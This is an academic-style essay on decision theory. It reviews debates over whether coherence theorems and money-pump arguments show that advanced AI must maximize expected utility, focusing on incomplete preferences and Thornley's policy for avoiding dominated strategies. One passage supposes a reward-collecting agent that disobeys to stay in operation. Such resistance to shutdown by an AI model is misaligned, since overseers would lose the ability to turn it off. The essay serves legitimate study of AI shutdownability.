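Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. If it strictly preferred X to both, it would foresee that moving on leads to a worse option, and take X. So if it moves on, at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X, and the policy allows the agent to choose that option. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out Y while the agent strictly preferred Y to Z. But the policy rules out Y only if the agent strictly prefers X to Y. By transitivity, the agent would then strictly prefer X to Z as well, so it would have taken X instead of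 moving on.

The reasoning extends to larger menus, because an option that the policy rules out is never strictly better than one it allows. In a longer series of trades, the agent can consider all the outcomes it can reach, pick one that none of the others is better than, and make the trades that lead to it. None of the options it turns down along the way is better than that outcome, so the policy never prevents the agent from reaching it.

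Choosing an outcome before trading matters more than the wording of Thornley's policy suggests. In a footnote, Thornley considers a rule from an earlier essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, which says to trade only for something strictly preferred to what one already has. That rule works against the single-souring pump. But suppose the trader would swap the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. An owner who follows Wentworth's rule refuses the first swap and never gets the extra dollar. Thornley's policy, read literally, doesn't prevent this either, since an owner who keeps the egg at the first step has not previously turned anything down. She gets the dollar only if she compares whole plans at the start and sees that two swaps would leave her with something strictly better than the egg. A later rule by Sami Petersen makes that comparison explicit.

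In the comments, Thornley went further than the essay's title, writing that it is "provably false" that any agent not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim, and an agent with preferential gaps that plans ahead and follows the policy is one, at least if only foreseeable losses count.

### Gustafsson's forcing money pump

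Gustafsson also has a forcing pump, which he calls the Precaution Money Pump. The owner again starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers. In the first two, the trader offers to go away in exchange for payment, and the other two are swaps.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, $1 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, $2 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
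| 4 | Album, $1 poorer | Egg |

She works backwards. At the fourth offer she has no preference between the egg and the album less a dollar, so she might choose either. At the third, accepting gets her the album. Refusing might leave her with the album less a dollar and can't get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept as a precaution. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less two dollars and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave her with the egg less two dollars, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg less one dollar. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers. If her gaps persist despite small differences in money, the trader can add more rounds at the beginning and demand a large sum.

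The argument depends on the precautionary step, which *Money-Pump Arguments* defends by returning to the single-souring pump. Accepting both swaps there is irrational, because the owner pays for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. He argues that it can't be the second swap, because by then she has already lost the chance to keep the egg for free. That loss is a sunk cost, so only the options still open to her should guide her. The irrational choice must therefore be the first swap, and it is irrational even if she then keeps the album, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later.

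The step about sunk costs relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Gustafsson calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy does take account of the other parts, which is how it avoids the forcing pump. After refusing to pay one dollar, the owner will not pay two. If she has refused the album, she will not accept the album minus a dollar. She ends up with the album or the egg, and has paid nothing. By Gustafsson's standard she has still chosen irrationally at some point, which is odd because she has lost nothing.

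One commenter on Thornley's essay found the precautionary step implausible in itself. Under the principle, somebody with no preference between apples and bananas should take a banana now rather than wait for a choice between an apple and a slightly worse banana, however unlikely she is to choose the worse banana. The commenter argued that this would make sense if the apple and the banana were tied, because even a tiny risk would break the tie, but that with a preferential gap there is no tie to break.

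### Rationality and prediction

Thornley's own reply is that Gustafsson is arguing about rationality, while the argument for AI risk involves a prediction. That prediction requires a different version of Decision-Tree Separability, namely that the choices of advanced AI systems will not in fact depend on options they can no longer reach. This version is false if any such system follows the policy, and a system with gaps has a good reason to follow it.

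Gustafsson's account of his aims supports the distinction. He writes that his argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. He also assumes that preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in even one possible situation, however unlikely, are irrational in every situation, because he thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. He may be right about rationality, but a system that will probably never meet the trader has little practical reason to change its preferences.

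Thornley's reply does not show that advanced systems would follow his policy of never choosing an option they disprefer to one they previously turned down. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice, but a system that had learned it too thoroughly might break this policy and lose money. It could stop the losses by either completing its preferences or adopting the policy, and the money pump alone gives no reason to expect it to complete its preferences.

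Gustafsson had already discussed something close to Thornley's policy in the last part of his case against *resolute choice*, the practice of sticking to a plan that one would not otherwise have followed. He distinguishes six versions. In most of them, the agent must act against its preferences, change them, or lose the ability to deviate. The exception is what he calls the Conservative Approach, from a 1995 paper by Wlodek Rabinowicz. Under this approach, an agent follows its adopted plan unless it prefers not to. Gustafsson concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if rationality required this, the pump for Completeness would fail.

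Gustafsson denies that rationality requires agents to stick to their plans. Suppose the owner plans to refuse every offer and has reached the fourth. She has no preference between keeping the egg and taking the album less a dollar. Presumably she didn't plan to take the album less a dollar because she could have had the album at no cost, but that is no longer possible. So Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in accepting now. Thornley can agree with all this. A prediction depends on whether agents will stick to their plans, and they can do so even if no one has shown that deviating would be irrational.

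Gustafsson does not appear to have replied to Thornley directly, but he is more cautious about this pump in a later paper. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) cite a money pump to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, then consider the objection that there are also money pumps against incomplete preferences. They answer that those pumps need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. In the 2022 book, Gustafsson had listed ten assumptions for the Completeness pump and six for the pump against cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson still call it "far from clear" that incomplete preferences are rationally permissible. Other philosophers have also continued to argue for Completeness. CitEc's *Johan E Gustafsson*, a page that tracks citations of his work, lists a 2025 paper by Lederman, Dean Spears and Christian Tarsney,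 "A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness".

### Gambles that have already gone wrong

One objection in the comments led Thornley to change the policy. Suppose an agent turns down a certain $10 in favour of a 90% chance of $100, wins nothing, and is then offered $9. It should accept, because $9 is better than nothing. But the original policy requires it to refuse, because it has already turned down $10, which it strictly prefers to $9.

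Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where "no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime". The agent can now take the $9. It ends up with less than the $10 it could have had, but Thornley considers this bad luck rather than a reason to revise its preferences.

Read literally, the restriction exempts too many cases from the policy. Suppose the trader in the single-souring pump tosses a coin between the first offer and the second, and nothing depends on how it lands. The toss resolves some uncertainty, so the policy no longer stops the owner from buying back the egg at a loss. Thornley presumably meant only uncertainty that affects how good the options are.

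The commenter who raised the problem proposed a different fix, which also deals with the coin. The agent first uses its preferences to rule out whatever options it can, and applies the original policy only if several remain and it has no preference between them. It would take the $9, because it prefers $9 to nothing. It would also refuse to buy back the egg, because it has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, and it remembers having given up the egg for free.

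### Trades that the agent did not foresee

The assumption that the agent knows every trade in advance is harder to defend. An agent that never expected the second offer in the single-souring pump can still follow the policy and refuse it. But without foresight, it loses the guarantee that the policy will always leave it an acceptable option and that it will steer towards the best outcomes within reach. In the essay, Thornley argues that a loss of this kind need not indicate a defect in the agent's preferences, since its lack of knowledge could be to blame instead.

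A commenter replied that the agent would then do better to replace its gaps with indifference, which works whether or not it knows what choices it will face. Thornley answered that complete preferences don't protect an agent that lacks this knowledge either. Suppose the owner gives up the egg because she expects her next choice to be between the egg less a dollar and the egg plus a dollar, but she actually has to choose between losing one dollar and losing two. She ends up worse off than if she had kept the egg, even though she can rank all of these options.

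The commenter then described a case in which only the gap causes harm. The agent first chooses between the egg minus a dollar and the album minus a dollar, without knowing what will follow.

- If it takes the egg less a dollar, its next choice is between the egg at no cost and the album less a dollar.
- If it takes the album less a dollar, its next choice is between the album at no cost and the egg less a dollar.

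An agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album always gets its dollar back at the second step. An agent with a preferential gap has no preference at that step, and if it flips a coin, it stays a dollar short half the time. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this, because the agent has never knowingly turned down anything better. The commenter granted that this doesn't strictly show incomplete preferences to be mistaken, but thought the mixed results were intuitively worse.

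This objection is stronger than Thornley's answer to the first version allows for. Blaming the agent's losses on ignorance is a reasonable defence if the question is whether its preferences are rational. But Thornley insisted against Gustafsson that the question is what advanced AI systems will be like, and no system will know every trade it will be offered. If agents with gaps tend to lose more than agents without them in situations that neither can foresee, then designers have some reason to favour complete preferences, and competition will tend to favour them to some degree. The strength of these pressures would depend on how often such situations arise and how much more the agents with gaps lose in them. One commenter expected a superintelligence to forecast well enough to avoid most of these situations, and to lose little in the rest compared with what it gained elsewhere.

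Thornley came to share some of this doubt. Elsewhere in the thread, while discussing a money pump for Transitivity, he wrote that he had become less convinced that knowing trades in advance is a reasonable assumption for predicting how advanced AI will behave.

### Cyclic preferences and the cost of memory

Another objection is that a similar policy seems to protect cyclic preferences too. An agent can avoid any money pump by refusing the trade that would complete it, or by never trading at all, and a commenter pointed out that this works even for an agent with cyclic preferences. If such a policy is enough to defend preferential gaps, then money pumps would give no reason to reject any preferences.

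One reply is that the proof of Thornley's policy assumes that strict preferences are transitive, which rules out cycles. The agent in the classic pump has cyclic preferences, so it can keep its money only by refusing a trade it strictly prefers to make. An agent with a preferential gap can decline to buy back the egg without giving up anything it wants. Gustafsson makes the same distinction. He thinks it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice, but accepts that this objection does not apply to the Conservative Approach.

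The commenter did not conclude that agents with cyclic preferences should always change them. A rule against completing money pumps has drawbacks, but so does changing one's preferences to fit the axioms, which means giving up some of what one cares about. Depending on how large these drawbacks are, an agent might do better to accept an occasional loss.

The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. In Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences, agents can remember their past options, but he denies that these memories give them a reason to choose differently now. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* doesn't quite capture this view when it objects that his argument seems to assume that agents have no memory.

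Memory does take up resources, and another of Thornley's commenters urged him to ask whether an agent could do better by using those resources for something else. But the agent doesn't need to remember every option it has refused. If the owner has turned down both the egg and the egg less a dollar, she needs to remember only the egg, because anything worse than the egg less a dollar is also worse than the egg. An agent with many gaps could still build up a long list of refused options that it can't rank against one another.

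Complete preferences can also require a lot of computation, and one commenter suggested that a highly intelligent system might accept some incompleteness to avoid computing a preference for every possible trade. Gustafsson had considered a similar worry and compared the agent to a calculator, which uses a compact procedure to add any two numbers instead of storing every sum. For Lederman's consumer, a fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would be such a procedure, and it would take much less memory than recording every basket of fruit the consumer had refused.

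## The exchange over what counts as a coherence theorem

Rohin Shah agreed with Thornley that Completeness is doubtful, and had made much the same criticism in different words in 2018. But in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he objected to the essay's title and to its claim that an error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade. Shah thought coherence theorems plainly exist, and he wrote one out.

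### Shah's theorem

The essay contrasts theorems with money-pump arguments, on the grounds that a theorem needs no substantive assumptions. Shah called this confused, because a theorem usually has the form "suppose X, then Y", where X is an assumption. In his view, a theorem differs from an informal argument only in using strict rules of inference to get from X to Y. A money-pump argument can therefore become a theorem once somebody states its assumptions exactly.

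In Shah's example, an agent can move between possible worlds, and A(x, y) is the most it would pay to switch from world x to world y. A negative price means that the agent would have to be paid to switch. A money pump is a series of switches that ends in the world where it began, with the agent having paid more than zero overall. The theorem is that if no money pump exists, then for any three worlds,

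if A(w₁, w₂) > 0 and A(w₂, w₃) > 0, then A(w₃, w₁) < 0.

To prove it, suppose the agent would pay for each of the first two switches and would also switch from w₃ back to w₁ for free or pay to do so. The three prices would then add up to more than zero, and the agent would be back at w₁ with less money. This is a money pump, which contradicts the assumption. Because the prices can't add up to more than zero, an agent that pays $3 for the first switch and $2 for the second must demand at least $5 to switch back.

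Shah pointed out several assumptions that a critic might dispute. One is that someone will be there to run the money pump. Another is that prices are fixed, so they can't depend on what the agent did earlier, which excludes any agent that follows Thornley's policy of remembering what it has turned down. Shah also thought that having a price for every switch assumes Completeness.

Thornley accepted the theorem but denied that it was a coherence theorem in his sense, because it doesn't conclude that the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility. It shows only that the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles, whereas the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes full Transitivity, which also covers weak preferences.

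For example, suppose an agent would pay $1 to switch from w₁ to w₂ and $1 to switch from w₂ to w₃, but would have to be paid $1 to switch directly from w₁ to w₃. It demands $5 for any switch in the other direction. No round trip loses it money, so Shah's condition allows it, even though no utility function over the three worlds fits its preferences. The agent could also refuse a free switch from w₁ to w₃ and then get there through w₂, paying $2 for a world it could have had for free.

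Shah had said that his result would need some strengthening, which he thought "very doable". Thornley replied that, according to Gustafsson, a money pump for the stronger kind of transitivity requires Completeness. Shah granted this too, but said it did not change his position because he was willing to list Completeness as an assumption.

He may have conceded more than he had to, because having a price for every switch doesn't guarantee complete preferences. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg would demand $5 to swap it for the wedding album and, once she had the album, $5 to swap it back. Whichever one she had, offering her the other plus a dollar wouldn't get her to trade. She behaves like someone with a preferential gap, and nobody can pump her for money in Shah's sense.

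### Antecedents and assumptions

Thornley answered the point about assumptions with an example from elementary logic, the statement "if James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried". To prove it, one can temporarily assume that James is a bachelor. But the finished statement doesn't depend on that assumption, and is true even if James is married. Logicians say that the proof has *discharged* the assumption. The "if" clause is an antecedent, not an assumption. A theorem is a conclusion that can be proved with no undischarged assumptions.

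This is correct, but it doesn't distinguish theorems from money-pump arguments, since Shah had just rewritten a money-pump argument as a conditional with all its assumptions in the "if" clause. Whether the assumptions hold matters more when someone uses a theorem to make a prediction. "If an agent has complete preferences, then Y" is true whether or not any AI system has complete preferences, but it gives no grounds for expecting Y of a particular system until somebody shows that the system's preferences are complete.

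### What Shah conceded

After Thornley explained his usage, Shah restated it. A coherence theorem in Thornley's sense may assume only that the agent avoids dominated strategies, and must conclude that a utility function represents the agent. Shah agreed that there are no such theorems, but he called the definition "pretty weird" and thought it a poor choice for teaching and for persuading people.

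He then asked whether Thornley would accept this English description of a theorem: an agent that has complete, transitive preferences and doesn't pursue dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. Thornley said yes. They later agreed on a shorter version that mentions only complete preferences and the avoidance of dominated strategies.

Both versions still omit the Continuity condition. An agent that cares about money only to break ties between equally safe options has complete, transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, but it violates Continuity, so no ordinary utility function represents its preferences. The complete class theorem excludes this agent by assuming numerical utilities. Neither Shah nor Thornley mentioned the omission.

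Their slip supports Shah's defence of the writers Thornley had criticized. Shah wrote that translating mathematics into English is tricky because important assumptions are often hidden in the definitions of the terms. Authors have to choose which assumptions their audience needs to hear about, so he thought it unreasonable to fault a summary merely for not listing every antecedent. He did think it fair to criticize one for failing to highlight an antecedent that seriously limits the conclusion. He would have had much more sympathy for an essay advising researchers to mention Completeness, though he himself would have advised them to argue for, or openly assume, the claim that the AI has goals.

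Thornley replied that translation wasn't difficult in this case. If the writers had meant the complete class theorem, they would have needed only to add the words "complete, transitive", and they probably wouldn't have also cited Cox or Savage. Thornley returned to the dispute in June 2024 and summarized Shah's view, crudely by his own account, as "the mistake is benign". He disagreed because complete and transitive preferences are a large part of what coherence arguments are supposed to establish. He also thought the mistake had probably kept researchers from considering AI systems with incomplete preferences, which might be easier to shut down.

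Thornley's case is stronger, even by Shah's own standard. Completeness is not a technicality in an argument that advanced AI will have a utility function, because having a utility function entails having complete preferences.

### Shah's argument from 2018

Shah bases his claim to have already made the criticism on his post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. The post mainly argues that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, a point Grace later granted with her example of the twitching creature. A utility function can assign values to entire histories of the world, including everything the agent does, so one can always choose a function that gives the highest value to exactly what the agent did. Maximizing a utility function therefore doesn't imply pursuing a goal in any worrying sense.

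One commenter, who had co-written a paper using a similar construction, added that the agent must get no reward at any step after it disobeys. Otherwise, an agent that collects a reward at every step might disobey once to stay in operation and collect more rewards later. Shah accepted the point and said he had been assuming that the process never ends.

Shah later gave a more intuitive version of the argument. He imagined a universe without chance, where an AI can predict exactly what will happen. If AI is dangerous in our universe, he argued, it should be dangerous there too. But most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern probabilities, so they don't constrain an AI in that universe. The only remaining requirement is that if the AI chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. Shah found it absurd to suppose that this requirement alone could show that an AI would kill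 everyone.

Other writers mostly accepted Shah's logic. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that he was broadly right, though the issue is more complicated than he suggested. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument "technically sound" but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

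Shah thought he and Thornley were making the same point, and cited a section of his own post headed "There are no coherence arguments that say you must have preferences". Thornley agreed with the post. Both thought the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will be goal-directed, and Shah believed that plausible arguments for this exist.

But the two criticisms conflict if taken literally. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, then the egg owner's does too. Every agent could be represented as maximizing expected utility, and the claim that agents who can't be represented this way pursue dominated strategies would be true only because there are no such agents. Thornley's criticism applies only if we assign utilities to outcomes such as eggs and albums, and not to every detail of how the agent got them. He acknowledged this complication in a reply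 to another commenter, and set it aside by supposing that we know some of the agent's preferences, such as that it prefers an option with an extra dollar to the same option without it.

The two objections are therefore strongest together. Shah's argument shows that if utilities can attach to whole histories, calling an agent an expected utility maximizer rules out almost no behavior. The description is much more restrictive if utilities attach only to outcomes, but Thornley's argument shows that an agent can then avoid dominated strategies without fitting it.

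Thornley has a reasonable claim to have said something new. He wrote that he had never seen anyone point out that the first step of the argument for AI risk is false, but he acknowledged that a reader could have worked it out from earlier arguments by Shah and Wentworth that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. Shah still disagreed about whether people had been making a major error, but said he was less interested in that question.

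### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the essay's errors went beyond its title. Completeness seemed "quite reasonable" to him, and he challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacks it, in a situation that doesn't seem very dumb. Thornley replied that he was working on it.

Another commenter offered some candidates. A system that learns to imitate human values might pick up incomplete preferences from the people it imitates. A system might also be trained to do nothing in situations unlike those in its training, so that it sticks with the default there whatever trade-off is on offer. These systems were hypothetical, so they only partly met Habryka's challenge.

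Habryka also objected to Thornley's framing of the dispute, using an analogy from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a single group ranking can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Habryka wrote that, by Thornley's reasoning, he could publish a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", argue that Arrow's assumptions don't always hold, and accuse everyone who had ever mentioned such theorems of making an error. He thought people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed by such a post.

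The commenter who had offered the candidates thought the argument in this imaginary post would have some merit. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable instead of ranking them. If someone cited the theorem to show that all elections must be badly defective, one could reasonably ask whether some system outside its assumptions does better. Habryka replied that he had picked the example because he, too, thinks the voting theorems have gaps, though his objection is that they neglect methods that choose the winner by lottery. He would welcome a post about the gaps. He found it unproductive to define the term so that no theorem qualifies and then say that everyone who had cited the theorems was mistaken.

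The analogy is fair to the essay's title, which misled several readers. One of them wrote after skimming that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is of course a coherence theorem, and Thornley pointed out that he defines the term in his second sentence. The analogy is less fair to Thornley's main point, because people normally include Arrow's conditions when they present his theorem, whereas the writers Thornley quotes rarely mention Completeness.

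Habryka also argued that Thornley had attacked a position nobody held. He was "very confident" that almost none of the people cited in the essay believed that coherence arguments prove that every sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximizing expected utility. He said it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that obeys the axioms except in one tiny matter that never comes up. Yudkowsky had even written that a superintelligence could, with great difficulty, be designed to believe a logical falsehood.

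Thornley apologized for not being clearer. He was arguing against the weaker claim that any agent that can't be represented this way would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation, whether or not it ever arises.

Habryka's imaginary AI is not a counterexample to this weaker claim. Someone able to bring about the one odd situation could still exploit it, and in every other situation it would look like an expected utility maximizer. By contrast, as another commenter pointed out, an agent with preferential gaps may be impossible to exploit even in principle. Its departures from the axioms needn't be small or well hidden.

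### Whether anyone had made the claim

Thornley supported his account of common usage with an appendix of quotations from about a dozen papers, posts and talks. Shah said that Thornley's reading of them was unreasonable. The quotations vary a good deal when read in context.

The clearest example is Omohundro's 2007 paper, which claims to prove that any agent without vulnerabilities must have preferences "representable by a utility function". He was describing a result he believed he had proved in his own appendix, not loosely summarizing someone else's theorem.

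Yudkowsky came close to saying the same thing. On his Arbital page about why optimized agents appear coherent, he described a family of theorems about agents that fit no consistent utility function and no coherent probabilities, and wrote that such agents "will exhibit qualitatively destructive behavior". He was more tentative in the passage that Thornley quotes from the 2017 essay, writing that "we ought to be able to show" that a certain pattern of choices corresponds to a dominated strategy. He also acknowledged there that his demonstrations "aren't the professional-grade coherence theorems".

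A comment on that essay, headed "Things To Take Away From The Essay", may be the most telling example, because the commenter was trying to be careful. The commenter warns readers not to confuse the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem with the main coherence theorems, which don't take probabilities as given, and then says those theorems show "roughly" that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or "throws away resources in a pareto-suboptimal manner". The passage discusses what the theorems assume but doesn't mention Completeness.

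Grace wrote that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will make worse choices by its own lights, "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". A commenter defending her stressed these last words as a sign that she knew how limited the arguments are. They are, but they also make her sentence almost exactly the weaker claim that Thornley was attacking. A better defence is that she was reconstructing an argument Shah had criticized, and she introduced the reconstruction by saying that she was making no claim about her own beliefs. Her organization, AI Impacts, did assert something similar in its own voice, on a page marked as an initial version still under review.

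The appendix quotes Shah twice. He opens the 2018 post by praising coherence arguments and writes that anyone who deviates from expected utility theory "must be executing a dominated strategy". He was giving the background to an argument he went on to attack, but the sentence makes the claim without mentioning Completeness. The other quotation is a chain of reasoning from "no Dutch booking" to "AI risk". It comes from a footnote to his argument about the universe without chance, where he was describing a view he rejected, so it shows only that he thought other people held it.

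At least one quotation is weaker evidence than it looks. A post on money pumps says that people are open to exploitation "only to the extent" that they depart from the axioms. Read strictly, this means that agents who obey the axioms are safe, which is the converse of the claim Thornley was attacking. However, the post's next sentence says that using other decision theories is bad for your wealth, which suggests that its author believed both claims.

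Habryka was probably right that few of these writers thought they had a proof about every future AI system. Yudkowsky, for example, didn't expect real systems to be perfectly coherent. But several of them published the weaker claim without mentioning Completeness, and Thornley was entitled to answer it. When a later critic suggested that Thornley, who posts as EJT, had picked a weak version of the argument, Thornley replied that that version "was prominent on LW for a long time".

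Shah had faced a similar complaint about his 2018 post. One reviewer thought Yudkowsky had meant only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility. Shah answered that it didn't really matter whether Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim, because readers came away with that impression. Thornley's criticism also applies to the reviewer's version, since Lederman's consumer purposefully pursues apples and oranges without a fixed exchange rate between them.

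### Thornley's dilemma

Several commenters proposed looser definitions of "coherence theorem". One suggested that it means any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. Another preferred Yudkowsky's formula, which says that anyone who avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour (X) can be seen as having a certain kind of coherence (Y). Thornley did not object to either definition as a use of words, but he replied that the argument for AI risk fails however X and Y are filled in.

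| Meaning of "coherence theorem" | Do any exist? | What the argument for AI risk would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent that avoids dominated strategies is representable as maximizing expected utility | No | A theorem of this kind |
| The same, for agents that already have numerical utilities for outcomes | Yes, the complete class theorem | A reason to expect advanced AI to have such utilities |
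| Any agent that follows certain principles has a certain property | Yes, including the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Cox | A reason to expect advanced AI to follow the principles that yield a utility function |

One critic answered that this was "totally fine", because "coherence theorems" describes a rough category and a definition shouldn't guarantee the validity of every argument built on it. Thornley agreed that people could use the name for whatever category they liked. But he held that a premise has to be true and support the conclusion under the same interpretation, and that no interpretation of this premise meets both conditions.

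The dilemma is a sound criticism of the argument as Thornley stated it, with a theorem as its first step. It doesn't rule out an argument that uses one of the real theorems and defends the missing assumption separately. For Completeness, that defence would probably have to be a money pump, and it would have to work against agents that remember what they have turned down.

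## The exchange with Yudkowsky over agents that are incoherent but not dominated

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing defence of Completeness in a short comment on *There are no coherence theorems*. He began by saying that the author didn't seem to realize that representation theorems and coherence theorems are different. This was unfair, since the essay's main complaint about the representation theorems is that they don't mention dominated strategies. He then quoted Thornley's paragraph on the complete class theorem, which notes that the theorem assumes Completeness and Transitivity, and offered a money pump for each assumption.

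Yudkowsky's money pump for Transitivity was the familiar cycle of trades in which an agent pays pennies and ends up with what it started with. For Completeness, he said that whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, and the agent would presumably not object because it had no preference either way. The complete class theorem would then supply the rest of the argument, so at least one coherence theorem would exist and the essay's title would be false.

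Thornley answered that neither money pump works. The penny cycle shows only that preferences should be acyclic, a weaker requirement than Transitivity. The swaps fail against an agent that follows his policy of never choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it has turned down.

The argument from swaps assumes that an agent will agree to any trade it doesn't disprefer. This policy is safe for an indifferent agent but not for one with a preferential gap, which loses nothing it wants by refusing. One commenter wrote that he wouldn't object to swapping goods he was indifferent between, but might well object if he found them incomparable. Asked what such an agent would do, he suggested that it might stick to whatever fitted its past trades, notice a conflict in its own preferences, or end up "halting and catching fire".

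Yudkowsky's construction also lacks the numerical utilities that the complete class theorem needs, because even a complete and transitive ranking doesn't supply them. Neither participant mentioned this problem.

### The rock

Yudkowsky asked how the policy was supposed to escape the theorem's conclusion and asked for a concrete example. He added that "we care about domination, not representability at all". Thornley replied that the theorem has no conclusion about agents with incomplete preferences. He also thought anyone who predicts that AI systems will look like expected utility maximizers has to care about representability, because a system can't look like one unless it can be represented as one.

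Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock. The complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, he wrote, because a rock has no preferences. He wanted an example of something powerful that steers the future, can't be viewed as Bayesian, and still isn't dominated.

Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits the rock, and no policy scores higher on it than the rock's. A preferential gap requires at least one strict preference, such as the egg owner's preference for the egg over the egg less a dollar. A rock represented this way has no strict preferences, so no option can be sweetened or soured for it, and the test for a gap can't be applied.

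This answers the rock example, but Yudkowsky also mentioned things intermediate between agents and rocks, which lack preferences about various matters, and complained that Thornley would refuse to call them dominated. An agent with fewer strict preferences does have fewer ways to lose by its own standards, so being undominated is weak evidence of competence in an agent that compares few options.

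### The demand for an example

Thornley had offered an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that has no preference between A and B, and still has none when A is replaced by A-, which it likes less than A. He expected that this wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky, and said he didn't know what else to make concrete. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to see what the agent does "under a couple of different sense inputs", so that somebody could point to the behaviour and call it incoherent yet not dominated.

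In the next reply, the other participant asked Yudkowsky what he meant by "incoherent", assuming that he didn't mean "not maximizing expected utility" because that would make the discussion circular. Yudkowsky brought up the rock again and asked whether Thornley had any disproof that didn't consist of pointing to rocks and rocklike things. His response still used the phrase "not coherent" without explaining it, as the other participant complained.

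The exchange stalled because Yudkowsky wanted an example of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and neither obvious meaning of "incoherent" made that a meaningful demand. If it means "not representable as maximizing expected utility", Thornley had already described such an agent. If it means "self-defeating", no such agent could exist. Yudkowsky needed a third meaning, some visible disorder in behaviour, and he didn't say what that disorder was.

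However, his request for different sense inputs mattered more than it seemed to. Suppose a coin flip decides which choice the egg owner faces. On heads she chooses between the egg and the album, and on tails between the egg minus a dollar and the album, so she has four possible plans.

| On heads | On tails | Does some utility function fit? | Is there a plan she prefers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg less $1 | Yes | No |
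| Egg | Album | Yes | No |
| Album | Album | Yes | No |
| Album | Egg less $1 | No | Yes, egg on heads and album on tails |

The last plan gives her a half chance of the album and a half chance of the egg less a dollar. The plan above it in the second row gives her the same chances without losing the dollar, so she prefers the second-row plan if her preferences satisfy Independence. But Thornley's policy still lets her follow the last plan, because on tails nobody has offered her the egg at full value and she has turned nothing down.

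She can avoid the mistake by comparing whole plans before the toss. Each remaining plan fits some utility function, so an observer who saw only this test would find nothing incoherent. The gap in her preferences would show up only across separate problems that she hadn't planned for together. She might take the album over the egg in one, and the egg less a dollar over the album in another. So in this small case Yudkowsky's suspicion is right within a single problem, but Thornley is right about the agent's preferences as a whole.

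*What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior* (2024), a question posted on LessWrong, calls Yudkowsky's reply "dismissive and entirely inadequate". The reply was dismissive, and he never worked out an example that would have made his point.

Another commenter made more progress by asking what Thornley's agent needs in place of Completeness. The agent has to know what trades are coming, reason backwards and stick to a policy. The commenter thought the essay had actually shown that avoiding dominated strategies depends on meeting requirements like these, and Thornley agreed. He also accepted that an agent with one preferential gap might differ only slightly from an expected utility maximizer, but pointed out that agents can have any number of gaps, and that those with many may behave quite differently.

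### Free money

In a separate reply in the thread, Yudkowsky said that things are dominated "when they forego free money", and not only when somebody pumps money out of them. He had used this wider standard in an earlier conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, when he suggested a homework exercise in which students take an agent that seems to violate expected utility theory and either pump money from it or offer it money that it would pass up.

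Thornley's definition of a dominated strategy already covers forgone gains, since it requires only that a better alternative was available. The disagreement is about whether agents with preferential gaps forgo any gains. Two participants asked how the agent in Thornley's essay was dominated, and Yudkowsky doesn't appear to have answered.

A commenter critical of Yudkowsky's position tried to guess the answer. Someone who finds an apple and a banana incomparable might still swap the apple for the banana plus $10,000. Yudkowsky might then lower the offer until the person refused, say at $9,999, and claim to have found the hidden exchange rate between the fruits. The commenter replied that this would only be a *bid-ask spread*, like the difference between a dealer's buying price for a coin and the dealer's higher selling price. The person might demand $10,000 to swap in either direction, and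 no single rate would fit both demands. The commenter thought that expected utility maximizers, too, can have reasons to prefer inaction when they are uncertain.

The spread explains why refusing one offer needn't be a mistake but refusing two can be. Suppose the person has an apple and a banana, and demands $5 for a swap in either direction. One trader offers a banana and a dollar for the apple, and another offers an apple and a dollar for the banana. Each offer falls short of $5, so the person refuses both, but accepting both would leave them with an apple, a banana and two extra dollars. An agent that valued the fruits at definite prices would accept at least one offer, because at least one would give it something worth more than it gave up. Refusing both is the same kind of waste as in Yudkowsky's story of the hospital administrator who pays different prices for a life.

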